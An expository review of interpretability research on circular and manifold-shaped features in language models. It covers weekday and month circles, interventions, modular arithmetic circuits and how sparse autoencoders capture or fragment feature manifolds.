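A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so it passes through the points for at most two of the seven days. With ε = 0.1, the band around the line is too narrow to include a third, and the mixture index is 2/7, or about 29%. If points filled the circle evenly, the index would be about 22%.

However, the seven points are reducible under the strict definition. We can draw a line through Monday and Tuesday and choose axes so that it becomes b = 0. Those two days then form p₁, with w = 2/7, and the other five form p₂. The same construction works for any finite set of points. If we blur each day into a small cloud, as varying context does in a real model, no line contains a positive share of the points and the heptagon becomes irreducible. Since a little noise reverses the strict result, in practice we have to rely on the two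 indices. These have no natural cutoff, and Engels and colleagues concede that the degree of reducibility they report may be subjective.

Chris Olah suggested in Anthropic's July 2024 updates that if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would favour one continuous feature over a collection of separate ones. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B, using phrases such as "very late on Tuesday". In the plane of the weekday activations at layer 30, phrases for very early in a day lay towards the previous day, and phrases for very late in a day lay towards the next.

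### Multidimensional does not mean nonlinear

A circle is curved but lies in a flat plane. The model represents a weekday at angle θ by adding cos θ · u + sin θ · v to the activation, where u and v are fixed perpendicular directions. Later layers can read both coordinates with dot products, and the model can add other features in other directions without changing those coordinates.

The original title of the Engels paper blurred this distinction, as had earlier work at Anthropic. When Elhage and colleagues defined linear representations, they referred readers to an appendix on multidimensional features but never published the appendix. Olah credited the work on circles with exposing the confusion, and used "linear" only for features that add and scale. Engels and colleagues cite Olah's discussion in the final version of their paper, which they retitled *Not All Language Model Features Are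 One-Dimensionally Linear*.

Scaling a linear multidimensional feature must change its strength but not its meaning, which limits the shapes it can have. For a circle, the distance from zero must represent the feature's strength and the angle its meaning. For example, doubling Tuesday's coordinates gives (1.25, 1.56), which has the same angle and still means Tuesday. The weekday activations in GPT-2 seem to fit this. Their direction of greatest variance tracks intensity, which appears as the radius of the circle, and Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole structure is best thought of as a cone.

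This also explains why standard probing and steering can still work. A probe for Tuesday finds the Tuesday ray, which is an ordinary direction. But there is a ray for every angle, and no reason to treat any particular seven as the basic units.

Scaling fails if we instead treat the two coordinates as separate one-dimensional features, because doubling Tuesday's first coordinate alone gives 1.25, which isn't the cosine of any angle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) make this point about what they call value-coding features, directions along which a model stores a number such as a cosine or a map coordinate. They think such features may be an exception to linearity in Olah's sense, even though a linear probe can read them.

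Lee and colleagues still follow the older usage and list the weekday and month circles among features with inherently nonlinear representations, although the circles are evidence only against the claim that features are one-dimensional.

### Finding circles with a dictionary

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find the circles. If an SAE has only two directions for a circle, it needs both to represent almost every point, so the two features will tend to be active on the same tokens. If it has more than two, they all lie in the same plane, so many will point in similar directions. Either way, a multidimensional feature should appear as a group of related dictionary entries.

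The search had three steps:

1. Group the dictionary's directions by how similar they are.
2. Reconstruct each activation using only the features in one group, skipping tokens on which none of them is active.
3. Plot the reconstructed points along their directions of greatest variance, and look for shapes that don't come apart.

On artificial data containing two circles in perpendicular planes, this procedure recovered both almost exactly.

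For GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly 500 of the groups. Those for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century stood out, each arranged in order around a circle. For Mistral 7B, they grouped the 65,536 features of a layer 8 dictionary into about 2,700 clusters and inspected around 2,000. Only the days and months were clearly interesting. In the Mistral circles, "weekend" also fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

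The researchers had picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye, so they checked whether their indices would have found them. When they ranked all 1,000 groups by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Another way of combining the two scores put months 105th, so the indices can narrow the search, but someone still has to inspect the candidates.

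Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that the important finding is the order of the days. Related words might well share a plane, but seven days placed around a circle at random would have a 1 in 360 chance of falling in calendar order in either direction, and twelve months about 1 in 20 million. The basic picture of superposition doesn't predict any order, because any set of nearly perpendicular directions would serve equally well. A dictionary's labels could therefore all be correct and still omit the order, which is present only in the positions of the directions.

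The order of the months has a simpler explanation than a two-dimensional feature. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a chunk of Wikipedia text. Each month was a separate input, either present or absent, so the months were twelve one-dimensional features by construction. When the network had 1,000 dimensions to store the record, its directions for the months still formed an ordered circle. January appears in the text with December and February more often than with August, and the network saved space by giving similar directions to months that occur together. With enough dimensions, the directions became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared. Words such as "Christmas" and "summer" also lay near the months they occur with, which might account for the position of "winter" in Mistral.

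Prieto and colleagues contrast this with networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 5 + 3 = 1 when the modulus is 7. No pair of numbers appeared twice in their data, so correlations couldn't produce a circle, but one formed anyway because the network used sines and cosines to compute the answer. Keeping only the sine and cosine directions, and replacing the others with their averages, left accuracy at 94%, while removing only the sine and cosine directions reduced it to 3%. A circle can therefore come from either the statistics of the text or the way a network computes its answer, and a plot alone may not show which.

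### Changing the day inside the model

The definition of irreducibility is purely statistical, so a feature can satisfy it even if the model never uses it. Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on interventions, but it would have required a chosen set of prompts and ruled out an open-ended search. Instead, they tested separately whether the model uses such features, on two tasks where a circular feature should be useful.

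One task had 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", and the other had 144 prompts about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. Of Mistral's 18 weekday errors, 13 were exactly one day too early. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do this arithmetic. It got 8 and 10 prompts right, about as many as random guessing would (7 and 12).

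The interventions changed the starting day at the token that named it. For a given layer, Engels and colleagues:

1. collected the activations at that token across the prompts and kept the five directions of greatest variance;
2. fitted a linear map from those five coordinates to the day's position on an ideal circle;
3. moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over the prompts, and let the model continue.

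Using averages in the last step removed other traces of the original day that the model might have used. The team ran 294 of these interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months. They measured the logit, or output score, of the originally correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for the new day. A negative difference means that the model now favors the new answer.

They compared this intervention with three alternatives. The first replaced the entire activation with one from a prompt containing the new day, which gives a rough upper limit on the effect. The second replaced only the part along the five directions of greatest variance. The third replaced the entire activation with the average, which carries no information about the day. In early layers, moving the point on the circle worked nearly as well as replacing the entire activation, and usually better than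 replacing the five directions. The comparison with the five directions somewhat favours the circle, because that swap left the rest of the activation in place, including any other traces of the original day. The effect faded around layers 15–17, where attention copies the day to the final token.

At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference for weekdays was −2.58, meaning the new answer was typically about 13 times as likely as the old one. The plane found by the SAE search did almost as well, at −2.01, or about 7.5 times as likely. It also transferred better to other layers. At layer 6, the circle fitted to layer 8 had no useful effect (0.03), while the SAE plane scored −2.32. This is good evidence that dictionaries are useful as a search tool, because the SAE had captured a plane that the model uses even though no single dictionary entry corresponded to it.

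Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points where days don't normally lie. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles and distances from the centre of up to twice the circle's radius. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, and they concluded that it treats the circle as a two-dimensional representation of the day. But the same pattern could arise if a later layer had a separate detector for each day, which took a dot product with that day's direction. The detector closest in angle would then respond most strongly at any distance from the centre. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model calculates with angles or detects seven separate days.

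Engels and colleagues found another circle where Mistral produces its answer. They took the layer 25 activations at the final token and subtracted everything a regression could predict from the starting day and the number of days added, treated separately. The remainder formed a clear circle ordered by the answer. Patching suggested that MLPs, rather than attention, compute this answer. The researchers suggest that these MLPs may use trigonometry, as small networks trained on modular addition do, but they didn't identify the steps. Later work has examined how the circle is used.

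### How many features fit

Allowing for multidimensional features changes the superposition hypothesis. In the version that Engels and colleagues propose, an activation is still a sum of sparse features that far outnumber its dimensions, but each feature fᵢ can be a short vector, which a matrix Vᵢ places in its own small subspace:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each feature must be irreducible. Any two subspaces must be nearly perpendicular, meaning that unit vectors from one have dot products of at most δ with unit vectors from the other. Features must also be independent of one another on the inputs where they are active together, which is a strong requirement for features learned from text.

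On this view, seven dictionary entries for weekdays count as one feature with two dimensions. But a plane takes up more room than a line. In a space of d dimensions, we can fit at least e^(Cdδ²) directions whose overlaps stay below δ, where C is a constant. One way to make planes is to group these directions in pairs. Vectors in two such planes can overlap a little more than twice as much as the original directions do. For example, directions with overlaps of up to 0.05 give planes with overlaps of up to 0.11. To keep the planes within δ, we therefore need directions that overlap by only about δ/2, and because the formula contains δ², this cuts the exponent to a quarter. For features with up to k dimensions, the guaranteed number is about

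(1/k) e^(Cdδ²/k²)

If the formula for single directions guaranteed e²⁰ features, or about 485 million, the one for planes would guarantee e⁵/2, or about 74.

The real reduction in the number of features may be much smaller. These formulas give the number of features that one construction guarantees, and the upper limit that Engels and colleagues derive barely changes when features occupy planes instead of lines. The calculation also assumes that every feature has the maximum number of dimensions, but a model could store most features along single directions and use planes only for the few that need them.

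That would be consistent with the search finding so few circles, but a weak search would also have found few. Engels and colleagues note that their clustering may have missed features, that most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, and that they may not have recognised some of the shapes they saw. Mendel suspects that researchers noticed circles because earlier work on modular addition had taught them to look for circles. One of the paper's authors replied that most of the roughly 2,500 clusters they plotted showed no obvious structure. Multidimensional features may be more common in other kinds of model. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun found that most concepts in the vision models they studied were multidimensional. Their method learns subspaces from the start instead of grouping single directions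 afterwards.

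## Whether the model computes with the circle

A plot of the weekday circle can suggest three different claims:

- The shape is present. The activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order.
- The model uses the shape for the task. It finds the day three days after Friday by moving along the circle.
- The shape is continuous. Points between two days also mean something, such as a time late on Tuesday.

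Engels and colleagues had good evidence for the first claim. They also found that moving an activation around the circle changes the model's answer, which seems to support the second claim, and that phrases such as "very late on Tuesday" shift the activation towards the next day, which seems to support the third. Three papers from 2026 tested the second and third claims more directly.

### Adding by turning

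The idea that a network might calculate on a circle comes from research on much smaller models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. After training on 30% of the possible pairs, the network got nearly all the others right, and the researchers used its weights and activations to work out how it did so.

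The method is easier to follow with months. Give month number n the angle 30n degrees, so that August is at 240° and six months is a turn of 180°. Together they make 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or February. The network has coordinates rather than angles, so it needs three steps:

1. Look up the cosine and sine of each angle. August becomes (−0.5, −0.87) and six becomes (−1, 0).
2. Combine them with the identities cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b. The result is (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°.
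3. Score every possible answer c with cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c. February scores 1, January and March score 0.87, and August, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The first and last steps need only fixed matrices. The second step multiplies one input's coordinates by the other's, which the network does in its attention and MLP layers.

A single circle with 113 numbers on it separates right and wrong answers poorly, because the right answer scores 1 and some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network therefore used five circles, on which the numbers go around 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If the circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, while an answer that is one too high scores −1.97.

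Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. The network did no better than chance without the five frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed all the others. But a network that contains a circle doesn't necessarily use this algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites later work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

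### How Llama adds months

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts turning on a circle with adding along a line. A language model could find the month six months after August by adding along a line. It would count August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B does add first and convert afterwards. They tested it on questions about months, weekdays and hours, with offsets of up to twice the length of the cycle, and on plain sums such as "6+8=".

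The model's mistakes were an early clue that it might not be computing with the circle. On a circle, finding the month four months after November is no harder than finding the month four months after January. But Llama got every month question right when the starting month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, and only 55% right when the sum was larger. The largest offsets account for some of this difference, since accuracy was 31% for sums above 24, but it was still only 68% for sums of roughly 13 to 24.

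To find where the model combines its two inputs, Feucht and colleagues patched a small part of the activation at a time. They trained a matrix R, whose columns are up to 16 perpendicular directions, and replaced the activation only along those directions:

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Here h_o is the activation in the original run and h_c is the activation in a run on a different prompt. Training adjusted R, but not the language model, until the patch changed one chosen quantity. For example, patching the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

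Patching at the final token, just before the MLP in layer 18, could replace either the starting value or the offset in all three calendar tasks, with success rates of 93–99% on test pairs. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but patching could now replace the answer, with success rates of 85–98%. The answer to a plain sum also became available there, which suggested that one mechanism serves all the tasks.

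They then patched activations from one task into another. If the model represents "six months after August" as 14 at this point, an activation from "6+8=" should work in place of the month question's own activation. Patching it into a question about months produced February, and such patches gave the predicted month about as often as the model answers month questions correctly. The success rate was at least 40% on all three calendar tasks.

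The reverse patch is stronger evidence against the calendar circle. When Feucht and colleagues patched "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. These patches produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and they never produced a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, so they would have the same position on a twelve-month circle, but the patched model gave different numbers for them. For questions where the model had named the wrong month, such as twenty months after October, the patch still produced the correct sum in 63% of trials. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

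#### Circles for numbers

The sum also lies on circles, but their periods fit the decimal system. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition to look for circles with every period from 1 to 150, and reliably recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The number 14 has the same position as 4 and 24 on the circle with period 10, and the same position as every other even number on the circle with period 2. The same circles appear when the model answers calendar questions. They may also explain the answer of 114, because 14 and 114 differ by 100, which is a multiple of all six periods, so they have the same position on every circle.

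Much of the adding depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Feucht and colleagues selected them because their output weights overlap unusually strongly with the subspace that holds the sum. All the neurons they selected in the same way for months and weekdays, and all but one for hours, were among these 28. Setting the 28 to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86%.

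Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the residual stream, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function, so a neuron can combine the two inputs. In the hours task, for example, one neuron's first reading responds to starting hours that are multiples of five, and its second to offsets such as 1, 6 and 11. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and the outputs within each group add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on that group's circle. Two of the neurons track parity, and setting just those two to zero shifted probability towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

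Feucht and colleagues also set the sum directly by moving activations to another number's position on these circles. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The answers generally moved to the intended target, but the intervention used ten times the natural radius of each circle. They take the need for such a large radius as a sign that these features may not fully override later computation. The patching is better evidence because it uses values the model itself produces.

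The results for weekdays are less clear. The patching results fit best if Monday counts as 5, but steering was most consistent when Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, although removing the 28 neurons does make its answers worse. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

#### What the first interventions showed

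The calendar circle is still present in Llama. Feucht and colleagues found it in layer after layer at the token that names the starting day or month. At the final token, where the model adds, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22–25. (They searched only the five directions of greatest variance, so they could have missed a fainter one.)

Engels and colleagues moved the activation around the circle at the token naming the starting day, and the model's answer changed to match. Later layers therefore use the circle to tell which day it is. But the answer would also change if those layers converted the day to a number and then added. The experiment shows that the circle supplies an input to the calculation, but not whether the calculation takes place on the circle, and in Llama-3.1-8B it apparently doesn't.

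In Llama, the circle for the answer appears several layers after the addition, so it may just be how the model represents its answer. The same could be true of the answer circle in Mistral 7B. The Llama study did not analyse how the model turns 14 into February, so the calendar circle might still play a part in that step.

### Circles from word statistics

If the model doesn't add on the calendar circle, it may seem odd that it has one. The statistics of ordinary text are enough to explain it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied simple methods that learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. They measured the association between words i and j approximately as

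M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words together and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of finding each one. For months, the association depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January goes with March about as strongly as June goes with August. We can therefore write M_ij as C(i − j), where C is the same forwards and backwards.

The word vectors get their main coordinates from the eigenvectors of M, the patterns that the matrix only rescales. For months, a wave that rises and falls once a year is such a pattern:

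Σ_j C(i − j) cos(30°j) = λ cos(30°i), where λ = Σ_d C(d) cos(30°d)

This works because the months before and after month i contribute symmetrically, which cancels the sine terms. The matching sine wave has the same λ, so each month gets one coordinate proportional to cos(30°i) and another proportional to sin(30°i), which puts the twelve months on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples to the circle. Karkada and colleagues found that these predictions closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

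The circle doesn't even require the months to appear together. When Karkada and colleagues removed all month–month associations from the statistics, the word vectors still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" are more common in some seasons than others, so they carry enough information to recover the order. A few strongly seasonal words were enough, but number words were not.

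Prieto and colleagues' small text-compressing network also arranged the months in a circle. They got a circle without a network, too, by plotting the raw records of which months appeared in which passages along the two directions of greatest variance. They suggest checking whether a circular arrangement matches how often the items occur together, to tell circles inherited from the data from those the model computes. The arrangement of the months does match, so a circle of months is little evidence that a model does modular arithmetic.

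However, the origin of a circle doesn't settle whether a model uses it. A network could get a circle from its training text and then use it, and Karkada and colleagues themselves think that models compute with these structures.

### Between one day and the next

The best evidence for continuity comes from steering. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations at the final token for each answer, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved along it in 50 steps. They did this at layer 28 of 32 so that the model would have finished forming the concept.

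When they moved activations along the curve, probability passed steadily from each day to the next. When they moved in a straight line between two distant days, it jumped from one to the other without passing through the days between. They also fitted a curve through the model's average output probabilities for the seven days. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations. For months, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53.

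The link also held in the other direction. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the output follow its own curve. The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

This is good evidence that the order of the days matters close to the output, and following the curve seems to steer better than following a straight line. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the straight-line method replaced the whole activation and the curved one changed only 64 dimensions of it. The result is weaker evidence that the gaps between days mean anything. A path along the curve from Monday to Thursday goes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect the output to pass through those days as well. The output curve is also an interpolation between seven averages.

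#### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, repeated the steering at layer 2, much earlier in the same model. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", moved the activation of the day's token around a fitted ring, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. Equal steps around the ring hardly changed the output near each day but changed it much more between days.

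They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. For changes along the ring, sensitivity was 3.7 times as high between days as at the days in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Across all directions, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01, so the pattern is modest in Llama and nearly absent in GPT-2 XL.

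Earlier research had found that small changes to naturally occurring activations tend to have little effect on models, so Gupta and colleagues interpret the pattern as seven separate states with little meaningful between them. They acknowledge that nobody fully understands what causes these stable regions or whether they reliably mark natural activations. To check whether the pattern simply reflected the output tokens that name the days, they excluded those tokens. The pattern weakened but didn't disappear.

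We would also expect spokes if later layers had a separate detector for each day, and the first interventions on Mistral did not rule this out.

The smooth steering at layer 28 is compatible with all this. That layer is so close to the output that changing the activation changes each day's score fairly directly, and few layers remain to sharpen the effect. Gupta and colleagues checked this on the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering was smooth at the answer position in layer 28 but step-like at the day's token in layer 2.

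#### What might lie between the days

Low sensitivity is indirect evidence, so Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days. They tested the obvious candidate, time of day, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different clock times. Neighbouring days were 44–60° apart on the ring, so if the ring measured time continuously, times near midnight should lie at least 22° from the middle of the day. The largest shift they found was 6.3°. Early times moved towards the previous day and late ones towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had reported, but phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size.

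To see whether the small shift mattered, they used sentences that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering halfway to the next or previous day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along a "late–early" direction made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day along a direction almost perpendicular to the plane of the ring. In this case, an ordinary list of directions would describe the model better than a continuous circle.

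Another possibility was uncertainty between two days, which Gupta and colleagues tested with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly the wording favoured each day. As the wording became more even, the activation stayed close to one day's angle but moved towards the centre of the ring, ending up 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. When the wording favoured the other day, most activations were near that day's angle instead. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

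Finally, they took about 33,000 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. At first the points seemed to fill the gaps. The typical spread within each day was 0.65 times the ring's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. They then replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. The preceding text had mostly moved all seven days together, without turning them around the ring. This is a broad test of ordinary usage, but every excerpt ended in the name of a single day, so it would contain few cases that fall between two days.

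Gupta and colleagues don't dismiss the circle as an accident, and they accept that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven. Wurgaft and colleagues also steered along an open curve of ages from 10 to 100. Distances along the curve correlated with changes in the output at 0.999, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances. This is impressive evidence of order, but ages in whole years are still separate values, and the steering was again at layer 28. A continuous concept such as colour would be a better test.

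## Feature manifolds and how dictionaries break them up

Colours vary more continuously than weekdays or ages in whole years. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B about 900 prompts asking it to name a colour from its hex code, the six-character label that web pages use. At layer 19, the activations lay on a bowl-shaped surface along which hue and lightness varied. When they moved an activation through the average activations for successive hues, the model's probabilities for the colour names changed smoothly.

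Such a surface is a feature manifold, a curved, low-dimensional set of points in activation space that represent the values of one concept. Other examples are the weekday circle (if the distances between days are meaningful) and a model's representation of its running count of the characters in a line of text.

A manifold can span more dimensions than the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A circle spans two dimensions, but one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it. Llama's representations of years lie along a helix, which spans three dimensions but also needs only one number per point. A dictionary has to cover all the dimensions the manifold spans.

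Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points from several manifolds:

x = m₁ + m₂ + …

Each mᵢ is a point on a different manifold, and only a few of the network's manifolds contribute to any one activation. If every manifold is a straight ray from zero, then mᵢ = fᵢwᵢ, and the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use this model to state their results precisely but don't claim that networks satisfy it. They also say it is an open question whether the shapes they plot are manifolds in the strict mathematical sense.

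### Two dictionaries for one circle

Suppose the manifold is the unit circle, with points (cos θ, sin θ) and every angle equally likely. One dictionary has the four directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). It needs both signs because an SAE's feature strengths can't be negative. The point at 30° is about 0.87 times the first direction plus 0.50 times the third. This dictionary rebuilds every point exactly with at most two features active.

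Another dictionary has twenty directions, spaced 18° apart, and may use only one at a time. The nearest direction is never more than 9° from the point. If the angle between them is φ, the best strength is cos φ, which leaves an error of length sin φ. Since φ is spread evenly between −a and a, where a is 9° or π/20 radians, the mean squared error is

(1/2a) ∫ sin²φ dφ = 1/2 − sin(2a)/(4a) = 0.5 − 0.3090/0.6283 ≈ 0.008

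The variance of the circle is 1, so the dictionary leaves about 0.8% of it unexplained. With N directions, the error is approximately π²/(3N²), so doubling the number of directions cuts the error to a quarter.

If the circle held the twelve months, spaced 30° apart, each of the twenty features would be active on at most one month. As with the weekdays, the list would omit the order of the months even if every label were correct. Single features are also hard to interpret in the four-direction dictionary, because each is active over half the circle.

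The usual sparsity penalty is lower for the twenty directions, because the total strength averages just under 1 with twenty and 4/π ≈ 1.27 with four. With λ = 0.1, the loss, including reconstruction error, is 0.127 for the exact dictionary and 0.108 for the one that cuts the circle into pieces.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues say that a dictionary captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of features reconstructs every point on it to within a chosen error. The group may have no more features than the number of dimensions in the flat space that contains the manifold. This limit is a little too strict for a real SAE, because its feature strengths can't be negative. Under that constraint, two directions can't reach every point of a circle centred on zero, so the exact dictionary above needed four.

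Bhalla and colleagues call the alternative tiling, in which different features cover different regions, and distinguish two forms. In shattering, each region has its own feature, as with the twenty directions, and the active feature changes from one region to the next. In dilution, several overlapping features are active at every point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold. If each of the twenty features were active over 90° of the circle instead of 18°, five would be active at almost every point. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the worst case for interpretability because it provides neither a compact set of coordinates nor a clean division into regions.

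Their recovery theorem gives conditions under which capture must occur. For a manifold that takes up q dimensions:

- The dictionary must contain q directions that together span exactly the manifold's subspace.
- No two directions in the dictionary may overlap by 1/(2q − 1) or more. For a circle, the limit is 1/3, so any two directions must be more than about 70° apart.
- The dictionary must already reconstruct the manifold with little error.

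Under these conditions, an idealised procedure that searches for the strengths one direction at a time captures the manifold with an error proportional to the original error. The conditions are demanding. Even the four-direction dictionary fails the second condition, because it contains opposite directions and the usual measure of overlap ignores sign. Shi and colleagues object that the theorem assumes a spanning group that doesn't appear in measurements on real models, and that it replaces the trained encoder with the idealised search.

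To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, with six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and made every data point by adding one point from each of four manifolds. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 features, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

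With the fewest active features, the SAEs shared features across unrelated manifolds and split each manifold among them. With more active features, compact groups appeared, and with the most, the SAEs spread the manifolds across redundant features. The best setting depends on the measure. The score for rebuilding a manifold from a few features was highest at about 4 active features, while the features sorted most cleanly into groups at about 8–16. Four of these manifolds have about ten dimensions in total on average, so 8–16 is closer to what one would expect. The benchmark is also a mild test of superposition, since all 48 subspaces have only about 126 dimensions in total and would just fit without overlapping.

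### What SAEs do to Llama's manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the main analysis used the dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they picked the most useful features one by one and measured how well these rebuilt it.

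The reconstructions kept improving as features were added well past the number of dimensions the manifold takes up, so none of the designs had learned a compact group. Individual features were active over limited, overlapping stretches, which is the pattern of dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an account of the work by Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of it was done, uses temperature as an example. A feature labelled as cold weather and its effects is active at one end of the curve, and a feature labelled as extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are informative, but neither refers to a temperature scale.

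The results for years are harder to interpret. Most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. This looks like fragmentation if the helix is the real unit. But the same model represents numbers partly on a circle with period 10, so the last digit may be a distinct feature that the SAEs correctly separated. Similarly, if later layers process the weekdays as seven separate states, a dictionary with one feature per day hasn't fragmented them.

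### Spending a dictionary on one manifold

A dictionary has limited room, so ever finer pieces of a common manifold could crowd out features it hasn't found yet. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled this competition. They assume that each dictionary entry serves only one of the network's features and that those features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and the dictionary spends nᵢ entries on it, the average loss is

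p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on feature i when it is present. If every feature has a single direction, one entry each is enough, and a growing dictionary finds features in order of frequency. On a manifold, the loss may keep falling as the pieces get smaller.

Suppose that the i-th most common feature has frequency pᵢ proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold with n dictionary entries falls as n^−β. In the best allocation, an extra entry would reduce the total loss by the same amount on any manifold, so the number of entries for feature i, nᵢ, is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). The number of features found then grows in proportion to the dictionary's size, N, when β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) when β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, making the dictionary ten times as large multiplies the number of features found by only five, and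 the most common feature's manifold takes up about a third of all the entries.

Even one manifold could cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was far below α, a dictionary with 100 million entries found just 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs are in this situation, because nobody knows α or β for a real network. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, feature frequency fell with rank as a power law with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5–0.7. But in their formula the exponent is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative and the manifolds harmless. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34. They measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of 6–8 dimensions, which would be low enough to cause the problem.

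They think the strongest argument against the problem comes from spheres whose points varied in distance from zero. This is more realistic, since the weekday activations in GPT-2 also vary this way. SAEs trained on these spheres stopped improving at about two entries per dimension, probably one for each end of each axis, as in the four-direction dictionary.

A theorem by Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It applies to points in a subspace at a fixed distance from zero, and to a dictionary of perpendicular directions, one per dimension, that can already reconstruct all of them. Adding any new direction in that subspace lowers the best achievable loss, provided the sparsity penalty isn't too large. For example, the point (0.71, 0.71) has a total strength of 1.41 along the axes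 but only 1 along a diagonal direction.

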